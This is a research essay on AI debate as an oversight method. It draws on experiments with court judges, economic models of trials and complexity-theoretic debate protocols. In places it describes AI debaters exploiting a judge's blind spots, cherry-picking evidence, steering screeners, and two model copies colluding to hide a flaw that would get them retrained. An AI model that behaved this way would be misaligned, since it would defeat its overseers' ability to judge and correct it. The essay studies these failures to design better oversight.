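Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 sitting American judges at five judicial conferences. The judges' average experience ranged from 7 to 14 years across the conferences. They decided short written cases. Some got a version containing information they could not legally use, and others got the same case without it. In most of the cases, the judges first ruled on whether the information was admissible. For those cases, the last column below covers only the judges who excluded it.

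| What the judges had to ignore | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $175,000 settlement demand | Mean damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A $10 million settlement demand | Mean damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% (25 of 45) | 29% (7 of 24) |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49% (27 of 55) | 20% (7 of 35) |
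| The plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Mean damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Mean sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| What the police found in a search | Ruled that they had grounds to search | 24% (11 of 46) | 28% (13 of 47) |
| A confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 18% (9 of 51) | 21% (11 of 53) |

The first six differences are statistically significant, except the one for the fraud conviction, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off. The effect of the settlement demands looks larger in the mean awards than in the medians. The low demand lowered the median from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high one raised it from $700,000 to $1 million.

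In the case about the private talk between a client and his lawyer, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit over breakfast. A waitress thought she had overheard the discussion, and the studio's owner was in a coma. On a tape of the private talk, the consultant said he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Judges who ruled that they could not use the tape were still about half as likely to find for him as judges who did not know about it. This comparison leaves out the judges who admitted the tape, which probably makes the effect look smaller, since the judges who found the tape most relevant were presumably the most likely to admit it.

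The judges did much better in two cases, both about the constitutional rights of criminal suspects. In one, an officer searched a car without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun linked to a murder. Judges who knew this were hardly more likely to approve the search than judges who had to decide beforehand whether to issue a warrant. In the other, a robbery suspect twice asked for a lawyer, the police kept questioning him, and he confessed with details that matched the crime, including one the police had not told him. All but one of the 54 judges excluded the confession, and those 53 convicted him about as rarely as judges who had never seen it.

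With only about fifty judges in each group, these results are weak evidence that the judges ignored the information completely. In the confession case, a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 12 percentage points fewer convictions to 18 points more. In the search case, the researchers calculated that they had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of ten points.

It is also unclear how the judges managed it. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take constitutional rules more seriously than lawyer-client privilege. They point out that higher courts are more likely to review these two decisions, and that judges may follow rules of thumb, such as refusing a search when the only grounds are an officer's claim to have smelled drugs. They also suggest that judges may have believed the confession and then demanded stronger proof from the remaining evidence. A verdict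 alone would not show such a change of threshold, and the researchers did not ask the judges how likely it was that the man had committed the robbery.

Where Wistrich and colleagues tested for it, years on the bench made no significant difference to how much inadmissible information swayed a judge. They did not compare judges with laypeople, but Landsman and Rakos did in a 1994 experiment. Both groups learned that a defendant had taken safety measures after an accident, which the law does not accept as proof of fault, and the information influenced them about equally. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, Engel (2022) says that judges are not much better than jurors at disregarding such information, but cites only the 1994 experiment for the comparison.

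Far more research exists on jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to disregard it did not remove the effect. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes the 2006 paper's description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". When the evidence favored the prosecution, instructions worked less well if jurors were given no reason or were told that the evidence had been obtained illegally. Court judges had little trouble setting aside the illegal confession. The two findings come from different experiments, but together they suggest that legal training may teach people to respect a rule that excludes evidence, though not necessarily to weigh evidence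 better.

Some information is easier to ignore than other information. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, found that mock jurors could set aside neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people are best at ignoring information when someone has discredited it. In one study they cite, mock jurors used evidence that a judge had excluded as illegal, but ignored the same evidence when the judge excluded it as unreliable. This is encouraging for AI debate, where an opponent has a strong incentive to discredit false claims.

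However, early information can also change how people understand what comes later. Wistrich and colleagues illustrate this with a vague paragraph about arranging things into piles, which makes sense once the reader learns that it is about washing clothes. The reader can't then reread it as if they didn't know. Similarly, a judge who later rejects the main claim of a debater's opening statement could still interpret the other evidence in light of that claim.

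### The closed record

Exclusion rules would achieve little if fact-finders could look for evidence on their own. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare hearings, the Supreme Court wrote that a decision must rest "solely on the legal rules and evidence adduced at the hearing". The American Bar Association's model code of conduct forbids judges to investigate the facts themselves, and jurors may not do research at home. The main exception is judicial notice, which lets a court accept a fact nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the day of the week on which a contract was signed. One reason for the ban is that the parties cannot answer evidence they don't know about. If a judge finds a series of wheat prices online, the mills' economist has no chance to point out that it covers the wrong grade of wheat.

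On appeal, the mills cannot submit a better regression, but they can argue that the trial judge wrongly admitted or excluded evidence. Such arguments rarely succeed. By one count that Wistrich and colleagues cite, higher courts reversed only 30 federal verdicts for such errors in 1990, when federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year. In 16 of the 30, the judge had wrongly admitted evidence, and in the rest the judge had wrongly excluded it. Enforcing the rules of evidence therefore depends mostly on trial judges policing themselves. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, conclude that judges do sometimes rely on things outside the record, though no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases this and other failings affect.

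An AI debate on an open question has no such boundary. If two AI systems debate whether the mills overcharged, either can add an argument, a source or a calculation at any turn until the debate reaches its limit. In the court case, the economists exchanged their work before the trial, and each had time to look for flaws in the other's regression. A debater could run five hundred regressions between turns and present the one that best supports its side. If it does so in the last turn, its opponent cannot reply.

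The open record also has advantages. In the case of the bus that forced a driver off the road, a court has to decide without the night timetable if neither side brought it, but a debater can fetch it. A developer who doubts a verdict can also run the debate again with new evidence, which an appeal court generally can't do.

Laboratory debates over a fixed text are closer to a trial than to a debate in which debaters can use any source. When both debaters argue about one short story, the story serves as the record. It contains the answer, both sides have read it, and neither can bring in anything else. A judge who does well in such a debate has coped with selective quotation from a single text. Debaters who can draw on everything ever published about flour prices have far more room to select, so a judge's success with a fixed text is only modest evidence of success in the intended use.

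### Would court judges do as well without the filter?

There are reasons to expect they would do worse. In a bench trial the judge may hear evidence before excluding it, but the rules still affect what the lawyers bring. Lawyers drop evidence they expect the court to exclude and look for witnesses it will accept. A judge who has spent years hearing evidence filtered this way may have had little practice with the worst of what lawyers leave out. The settlement demands show what can happen when judges hear an interested party's number. The judges knew that the $10 million was a negotiating position, and the instructions reminded them that it was inadmissible, yet the average award nearly tripled. A debater could learn to open with an extreme figure.

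The other experiments give less support to this view than they seem to, because a debate judge does not need to be good at ignoring strong evidence. The consultant's admission on the tape was the best evidence in the case. If the question is what happened at breakfast, the judges who let the tape influence them were right, and the 29% who still found for the consultant may have given it too little weight. Most of the judges who ignored the confession acquitted a man who was almost certainly guilty. In a debate experiment with known answers, these judges would have scored badly for doing what the law required.

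Courts in continental Europe have fewer rules for excluding evidence, and American judges relax theirs in bench trials. Both practices suggest that professional judges can decide cases when less evidence is excluded. But they don't show how accurate those decisions are, since courts seldom learn the right answer.

A developer could test this more directly by giving court judges and laypeople a set of debates with known answers, some in full and some after a screener had removed personal attacks and unsupported second-hand claims. If the court judges did better than the laypeople on the screened debates but no better on the full ones, their advantage would depend on the screening.

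### Building a filter for debates

The obvious counterpart to a court's filter is a mediator who removes objectionable passages before the debate judge reads them. Sinnott-Armstrong considered a similar arrangement for bench trials, in which a second judge would decide which experts the first one heard, but thought it too cumbersome for overburdened courts. Wittlin's version is less burdensome: magistrate judges, who already handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts, could screen only the most harmful evidence. Workload is a smaller obstacle in AI debate, because an AI screener could read a transcript in seconds. A more serious problem is that the screener, like the judge, may know less than the debaters.

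Some rules of evidence are harder for a screener to apply than others. To recognize hearsay, a screener mostly has to notice that a debater is repeating someone else's claim. To apply Rule 403, the screener has to estimate how much support an argument provides and how badly it might mislead. Anyone who could do that reliably for a technical argument would have little need for the debate. The hearsay rule is easier to apply but suits debate badly, because almost everything a debater says about the world comes from authors whom nobody in the debate can cross-examine. A strict hearsay rule would therefore leave little except logic and arithmetic.

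An AI screener as capable as the debaters might be able to apply Rule 403, but the developer would have to trust it, which is also the problem with a neutral AI magistrate. If the screener were weaker, the debaters could learn in training which phrasings get past it and how to persuade it to remove an opponent's best evidence.

Courts rely largely on the opposing lawyer to object, which leaves the screener less to do. This could work better in debate than having a screener search the transcript alone. The opponent is as capable as the other debater, so it can find the flaw and explain it, and the screener has to decide only one narrow point. The debate judge should not see this exchange, because Steblay and colleagues found that evidence stood out more for jurors when one side contested it and the court then let it in. Courts often handle such objections out of the jury's hearing, and a developer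 could likewise leave them out of the transcript the judge reads.

Some filters require no expertise. Software can check that quotations are genuine, as Michael and colleagues' software did for quotations from a single story. With open sources, it could confirm that a paper contains a sentence, but not whether the paper is right or whether its next paragraph qualifies the claim. It could also rerun a calculation, but not check whether the debater chose the data fairly. The opponent would have to raise those points, and the judge would have to understand them.

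Length limits are easier still to enforce, and they stop a debater from overwhelming the judge with material. They also favor whichever side can make its point briefly, which may be the wrong side, since refuting a one-sentence false claim can take a page. A ban on new evidence in the final turn would be nearly as simple to enforce. It would stop a debater from introducing a regression too late for anyone to answer, although the debater could still present the most favorable of the five hundred regressions a turn earlier.

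## What formal models say about how able the judge must be

A filter would matter less if each debater reliably corrected whatever was misleading in the other's case. Economists have studied this in mathematical models of trials, and computer scientists in models of AI debate. Both found conditions under which a judge of very modest ability reaches the right answer. These conditions are hard to meet, and whenever one fails, the judge must rely more on their own ability.

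### Competition instead of sophistication

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when a decision-maker can rely on information from people who have a stake in the decision. In their model, the parties can leave things out but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) gives the example of a seller who proves that a product meets one standard but doesn't mention that it fails a stricter one.

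When there is only one interested party, the decision-maker has to be sophisticated, meaning able to reason well about what that party wants and what it could have shown. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) explain this reasoning in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*. Suppose job applicants know how productive they are, can prove it, and want the highest wage they can get. An employer who always assumes the worst that the evidence allows will learn the truth about everyone. The most productive applicants prove their worth to distinguish themselves from the rest. The next most productive are then the best of those who remain, so they do the same, and so on. A naive employer, who infers nothing from silence, overpays the less productive applicants who withhold their evidence.

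Suspicion of silence works less well when some people have no proof to offer. Suppose job applicants are worth 0, 50 or 100 to an employer, in equal numbers, and half of each group cannot prove their worth. Those who cannot prove it stay silent, and so do the applicants worth 0 who could. The silent applicants are then worth 37.5 on average, so an employer who reasons perfectly pays each of them 37.5, which is too much for those worth 0 and too little for the rest. A debate judge who treats every unanswered point as a concession risks the same mistake, because a debater may know that a claim is false without being able to show it.

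Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for this kind of reasoning and for prior knowledge of the subject. The jury in the flour case does not have to wonder what the bakeries' economist left out if the mills' economist will point it out. But the parties have to be opposed on the particular fact in question. If the bakeries and the mills had once joined in overcharging supermarkets, neither would bring it up, and a naive jury would never learn of it. Two copies of one AI model could likewise share an interest in hiding a flaw that would lead the developer to retrain them both.

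### A trial by coin flips

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a harder case for the jury, in which evidence costs money and the jury is biased as well as naive. As Botelho describes it, gathering evidence is like flipping a bent coin, where heads help the plaintiff and tails help the defendant. The jury wants to know p, the coin's chance of landing heads, which both parties already know. Each side pays for its own flips and shows the jury only those that help its case. The jury treats these as a random sample and combines them with what it already believed. It still reaches the right value of p, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

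A simplified version shows why. Suppose the plaintiff shows H heads and the defendant shows T tails. The jury starts out as if it had already seen a heads and b tails, so its estimate of p is

(a + H) / (a + b + H + T)

The defendant has to pay this fraction of a stake S. A flip costs c, so a head costs c/p to find on average, and a tail costs c/(1 − p). Write A for a + H and B for b + T. Each side keeps flipping until one more useful result would gain it only as much as it costs:

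plaintiff: S × B/(A + B)² = c/p

defendant: S × A/(A + B)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives A/B = p/(1 − p), which makes the jury's estimate, A/(A + B), exactly p. The side that the coin favors can find favorable evidence with less effort, so it finds more. The jury's initial bias changes only how much evidence each side has to present.

For example, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the stake is $125,000, and each flip costs $1,000. A jury with a = 8 and b = 2 starts with an estimate of 80%. The plaintiff then shows 10 heads and the defendant shows 10 tails, which moves the jury's estimate to 18/30, or 60%. A jury with the opposite bias, a = 2 and b = 8, sees 16 heads and 4 tails and also ends at 60%.

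The result breaks down easily, though. The table starts from the jury that leans towards the plaintiff and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Jury's estimate (the truth is 60%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 60% |
| Both sides can fake a result for the price of a flip | 50% |
| Flips cost the plaintiff twice as much | 43% |
| The jury starts with a = 32 and b = 2 | 80% |
| The jury counts every head as two | 75% |

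If the parties can fake results, evidence for either side costs the same, and the jury's estimate is 50% whatever the coin's actual bias. So it matters that software can check quotations in a debate. If one side pays more for its evidence, the jury's estimate shifts against that side. Using the same AI model on both sides removes differences in budget, but the truth can still be harder to demonstrate than a falsehood.

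The last two rows concern the jury. When the jury starts with an extreme belief, the plaintiff shows nothing, and the defendant gives up after six tails because more would cost too much. When the jury counts every head as two, both sides keep producing evidence, but the error remains. Botelho reports a similar conclusion from Farmer and Pecorino (2000), who changed Froeb and Kobayashi's model so that the jury's bias multiplied the evidence instead of adding to it. They found that competition no longer removed the bias and could make it worse.

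This suggests that, when choosing debate judges, prior opinions are less of a problem than uneven weighing of arguments. A judge who starts out thinking the mills are probably guilty may do fine if the debaters have room to answer, but one who gives double weight to any argument with a regression in it probably won't, however long the debate runs. Neutrality tests that only ask about prior opinions would miss uneven weighing.

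### Choosing between two interpretations

The two economists in the flour case have the same price data but disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this kind of dispute. Each side offers the court a statistical model of the evidence, and the court tries to choose the model that makes the evidence more likely.

If the court could always tell which model was better, both sides would offer the same one, the one that best interprets the data. If the bakeries exaggerated the overcharge, the mills could win with a model that fitted the data slightly better and put the overcharge lower. The mills would likewise gain nothing by understating it. The court only has to rank the two models it sees, though it could not have built the best one itself.

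Real courts make mistakes in ranking. Let L_P and L_D be the likelihood of the evidence under the plaintiff's and the defendant's models. In the noisy version, the plaintiff wins with probability

L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ)

where λ measures how well the court can tell the models apart. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely under the plaintiff's model. A court with λ = 0 is tossing a coin and picks that model 50% of the time. With λ = 1 it picks it 80% of the time, and with λ = 3 about 98%. Once the court makes mistakes, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, since an exaggerated model sometimes wins and pays more when it does. The exaggerations don't generally cancel out. Froeb and colleagues find that the court's decisions favor the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, and that this bias disappears as the court gets better at ranking or as the evidence grows.

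The noisy version seems closer to real trials, because it explains why opposing experts disagree so much. Subject knowledge also has more effect in it than in the coin-flip model. A court judge who learns some economics presumably gets a higher λ, which improves individual verdicts and gives both economists less reason to exaggerate. A developer could look for the same effect in AI debate. If debaters are free to choose their answers and those answers move further apart during training, the judge may be bad at telling good arguments from bad ones.

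Economists have not found that adversarial procedure is better overall. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared well-informed but partisan parties with a neutral investigator who knows less, and found that neither arrangement always does better. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, from *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, one party cross-examines its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something, and without safeguards this makes the court's decisions worse.

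### A judge who checks one step

Computer scientists describe a judge's ability by how much computation the judge can do. A weak judge works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can answer some questions alone, and more if someone supplies a proof for it to check, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Computer scientists call this larger class NP.

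Irving and colleagues asked how much an opposing debater would extend the range of questions a judge can settle. The judge's decision can be written as a function H, where H(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge, having seen question q, sides with Alice's statement x over Bob's reply y. Alice can win a two-statement debate if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y Bob chooses. Each further turn adds another "there is some" or "whatever" to this condition, which allows debate to settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Finding perfect play in many board games is in this class if the number of turns is limited.

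Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, so she says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob knows the upper half has only 10, so he challenges that half. Alice splits her 11 between two smaller ranges, Bob challenges one of them, and after about seven rounds Alice is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and Alice loses. For primes below a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds, but the judge would still only add up Alice's figures and test one number at the end.

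Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (single yes-or-no values). They also proved that the judge has to read at least about log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

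Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a judge must read around 20 bits to decide a question a million bits long. That figure is a minimum, since by their formula a computation of a trillion steps could require up to 43. Both numbers are small, and nearly all of those bits only identify which step to check. The judge makes only one substantive check, of a step that may be as simple as combining two bits.

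In these models, the judge can be far weaker than the debaters and needs no knowledge of the overall problem, but must get the last step right. A juror who misreads one exhibit in a long trial may still reach the right verdict because of the other exhibits, whereas a single mistake at the end of this kind of debate reverses the outcome. A dishonest debater can therefore win by steering the debate to a kind of step that the judge always gets wrong.

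### Flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where Alice's mistake is. Real debaters can know an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about factoring to show how a debater who is right can lose. Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these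 claims is false, but not which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement and lose the debate.

A more able judge would not help much, because the judge sees only the last small claim, which is true. The rules have to change instead. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judge decides who was closer. Alice earns points only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors.

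In the factoring example, suppose Alice's ten claims cover the numbers up to the square root, where exactly one factor must lie. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while insisting that one is false. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she doesn't know which 90% figure to attack. If she picks a range at random, she will probably pick one where her claim is true and Bob is off by 10 percentage points. If she then splits that range into ten, he will be off by about one point, which gains her almost nothing.

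The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has ten steps, all true and all necessary. Bob can again give each step 90% and insist that one is false. He will be only slightly wrong about any single step but completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only to stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, and a mathematical proof that needs all of its thousand steps has ρ = 1,000.

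Arguments from many pieces of evidence do better. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, or about one in four, and ρ is about 4. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and ρ is 50.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a simpler protocol. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there. In the case of the 66 papers, Bob needs to know how the argument fits together but not which papers are false. Each pick has about a one-in-four chance of landing on a false paper,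 so ten independent picks would miss all the false papers only about 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues' protocol has stronger guarantees than the 2025 protocol. In the 2025 protocol, an honest estimator wins on average over many questions, using a strategy that may depend on what the prover does. Under Li and colleagues' rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question. An incorrect answer survives a debate with d levels at most 1 − 1/ρ^d of the time, so catching it reliably takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is about a thousand debates, which is a lot but far fewer than the over nine billion checks needed to cover every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each level. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

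The practical advice for developers is to distrust arguments whose conclusion depends on every step. Courts can't refuse such arguments as easily, because a legal claim typically has several elements and the plaintiff must prove them all. But with three elements ρ is only 3, and many pieces of evidence may support each one. A long technical derivation is much worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and leaving the rest to debate. That would also spare human judges the steps where a mistake matters most.

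None of these protocols protects against a judge who is wrong about the final question, because they all model human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers assumed to be correct. But most of the interest in court judges is in whether their judgments are better than other people's.

### How 1% becomes 30%

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 proposal from UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. To measure ε, a psychologist would first have to specify the set of questions. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution (the questions people normally get) from the induced distribution (the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have learned to play well).

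The difference can be very large. For example, a hypothetical judge could be wrong on 40% of questions that depend on noticing a misleading baseline, such as a comparison of flour prices with a year when wheat was unusually cheap, and on 0.2% of all others.

| Kind of question | Judge's error rate | Share of ordinary questions | Share of questions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading baseline | 40% | 2% | 75% |
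| Everything else | 0.2% | 98% | 25% |
| All questions | | 1% wrong | 30% wrong |

Out of 10,000 ordinary questions, the judge gets 80 wrong because of baselines and about 20 wrong for other reasons, an error rate of 1%. During training, the debaters learn that baselines win debates, and after a while three-quarters of the final questions involve one. The judge is no less able than before, but now gets about 3,000 out of 10,000 final questions wrong, or 30%.

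A second judge might get 3% of questions wrong, with the errors spread evenly over every kind of question. On ordinary questions, this judge's error rate is three times the first judge's. After the debaters are trained, the second judge still gets 3% wrong, because there is no weak spot for them to find, while the first gets 30% wrong. Nobody's errors are spread that evenly, but the example shows that a ranking of judges on ordinary questions can reverse once debaters adapt.

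Irving's proposed remedy lets the opponent overrule the judge. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set. In the baseline example, letting Bob replace the answers to 1% of ordinary questions is just enough to cover every mistake the judge makes, so Alice can no longer win by exploiting those mistakes. But she also loses some true arguments, because Bob can replace correct answers too.

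Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps the choices consistent, and the developer can test Cliff on sample questions to check that the overruling stays within the limit. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

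The developer still has to choose which distribution to sample from. Developers can always observe the induced questions in the trained debaters' behavior, but an allowance of 30% would rule out most arguments. The natural distribution permits a much smaller allowance, but developers may not know what it is. A low error rate on ordinary questions helps only if Bob's limit also applies to ordinary questions, which lets him use all of it on the strange questions that the debaters actually bring.

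In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out what ε is. Many of the questions that matter have no ground truth to compare human answers with. The reply was that more resources can sometimes produce better answers. A team of economists could spend a week on questions that the judge settled in ten minutes, and the rate of disagreement would give some idea of the judge's error rate. This seems right unless the economists have the same blind spot as the judge. The reply also suggested raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it a little. This finds roughly the highest ε at which debates are still useful, but it doesn't show that the judge's error rate is below that value.

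Dai also worried that the remedy could be too strong. If Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question, he can devote all of it to that one subject. The questions that bear on flour prices are a tiny fraction of all the questions people might ask, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them and Alice could never win. In the version with Cliff, the developer makes the frozen copy after the debate's question is known, so the worry seems to apply there too. Measuring the limit against questions on the same subject would help, but then the developer has to decide which questions those are.

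### Ordinary cases and chosen ones

Research on court judges measures their performance on something closer to the natural distribution of cases. Experimenters write a few cases and give the same ones to everybody, and court records contain whatever disputes people brought and failed to settle. If a study showed convincingly that experienced court judges make half as many factual errors as laypeople, it would show this only for the cases in the study. The experienced judges could still have one bad habit that the laypeople lack, and trained debaters would need to exploit only that habit to mislead them.

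Trials are not entirely natural in this sense, because lawyers choose their arguments to suit the adjudicator. A court judge who has resisted good advocates for twenty years has passed a harder test than someone who has only answered an experimenter's questionnaire. But a lawyer gets perhaps a few verdicts a year, from different juries and judges, and usually learns little about what decided them. An AI debater in training can get thousands of verdicts from the same judge, and judge hacking has already appeared in experiments.

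Court studies are therefore more useful when they identify a particular weakness than when they report an average. For example, a developer who knows that settlement demands swayed the judges in Wistrich and colleagues' experiment can test whether debaters have begun opening with extreme numbers. A study that finds no such effect is less reassuring, because it tested only one number in one case, while a debater can try thousands of variations.

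A developer could compare court judges with other candidates by training debaters separately against each group, collecting the questions on which those debates end, and having a better-resourced panel answer a sample of them. The comparison would use the questions that each group faces. But it would go out of date, because debaters trained on the corrected verdicts will start looking for whatever the panel missed.

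## Experiments comparing court judges, lawyers and laypeople

To test adjudicators for a particular bias, researchers usually give many people the same case but vary one detail that should make no difference. If the decisions change with it, the detail is biasing people. When court judges, lawyers and laypeople all decide the same case, the differences between them can only suggest what legal training and experience do, because people aren't assigned to law school at random. Most of these experiments also measure bias rather than accuracy, and a court judge who ignores an irrelevant detail may still get the case wrong.

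### Politics and the reading of a statute

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether people's political values distort their legal reasoning. They recruited 253 sitting American state court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone had to imagine being a judge and decide two cases, each depending on an ambiguous statute.

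In one case, the law forbade leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves. In the other case, a police officer had warned a family planning center that a job applicant secretly belonged to a group opposed to its work. In one version the center provided abortion services, and in the other it counseled women against abortion. The law punished officials who "knowingly" violated a ban on disclosing such information, and the officer said he had never heard of the ban.

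The identity of the defendants or the center strongly affected the public's judgments, though it has no bearing on what "debris" or "knowingly" means. Kahan and colleagues measured values with four survey items, including one on whether society would be better off if wealth were distributed more equally. Among members of the public who favored social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among those who favored equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%.

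The table shows how much more likely people were, in percentage points, to find a violation when that result suited their values. The margins of error are at the 95% confidence level.

| Group | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Court judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

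The court judges clearly had less of this bias than the public and may have had none, but a small bias remains possible. The researchers calculated that the data fit a bias of zero 20 times better than a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times better than a bias of 5 points.

The lawyers did about as well as the judges, so the advantage probably comes from legal training and practice rather than time on the bench. The students' average bias was between the lawyers' and the public's, which would make sense if the skill takes years to develop. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the students had no bias, or that they had as much as the public.

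Judges and lawyers also agreed among themselves more than the public did. The public split almost evenly in most versions, while clear majorities of judges and lawyers decided that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law. This consistency is valuable in a court, where similar cases should end similarly, but in an AI debate, agreement among judges helps only if they agree on the truth. Kahan and colleagues deliberately chose statutes that could reasonably be read either way, so there was no right answer to agree on.

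### Expertise that stays inside the law

The same participants rated the danger of global warming, nuclear power, legal marijuana and several other things. On these questions, court judges and lawyers divided along political lines, as the public did.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment is specific to its domain. They borrow the term "situation sense" from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who used it for a trained ability to see what kind of case one is dealing with and which of its features matter. Strong chess players similarly recognize positions like ones they have met before, and mostly don't calculate further ahead than weaker players. Such a skill would not help anyone judge the risks of nuclear power. General reasoning ability is a less likely explanation, because earlier studies had found that people who score well on reasoning tests are often more polarized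 on such questions.

The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the first. In the legal cases, the researchers changed a detail and checked whether the verdicts changed, but for the risks they only asked people for their opinions. The answers show that court judges' opinions about the risks follow their politics, but not that the judges would unfairly weigh a good argument against those opinions. This difference matters a lot for AI debate because, in Froeb and Kobayashi's model of a trial, competing parties can correct a fact-finder's prior opinion but not uneven weighing of the evidence.

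Kahan and colleagues describe an older experiment by Redding and Reppucci in which court judges and law students considered research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, people's existing opinions were related to whether they let the research settle whether the penalty was constitutional. But when they ruled on whether a court should admit the research as evidence, opinions made a difference only among the students. Kahan and colleagues point out that people who already know other studies may reasonably give a new one little weight, and that whether a punishment is constitutional depends partly on moral views. Even so, the judges showed an advantage only on the legal question of admissibility, not on how much the research proved, which is the question a debate judge has to answer.

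Most questions developers would want to settle by debate are not legal questions. Asking whether an AI system is safe to release is more like asking whether a nuclear plant is safe than asking what "debris" means. Legal training might help more in a dispute about whether an AI agent broke a written rule, such as an instruction not to change files outside a certain folder. The debate judge then has to apply ambiguous words to known facts, as the participants did in the water container case.

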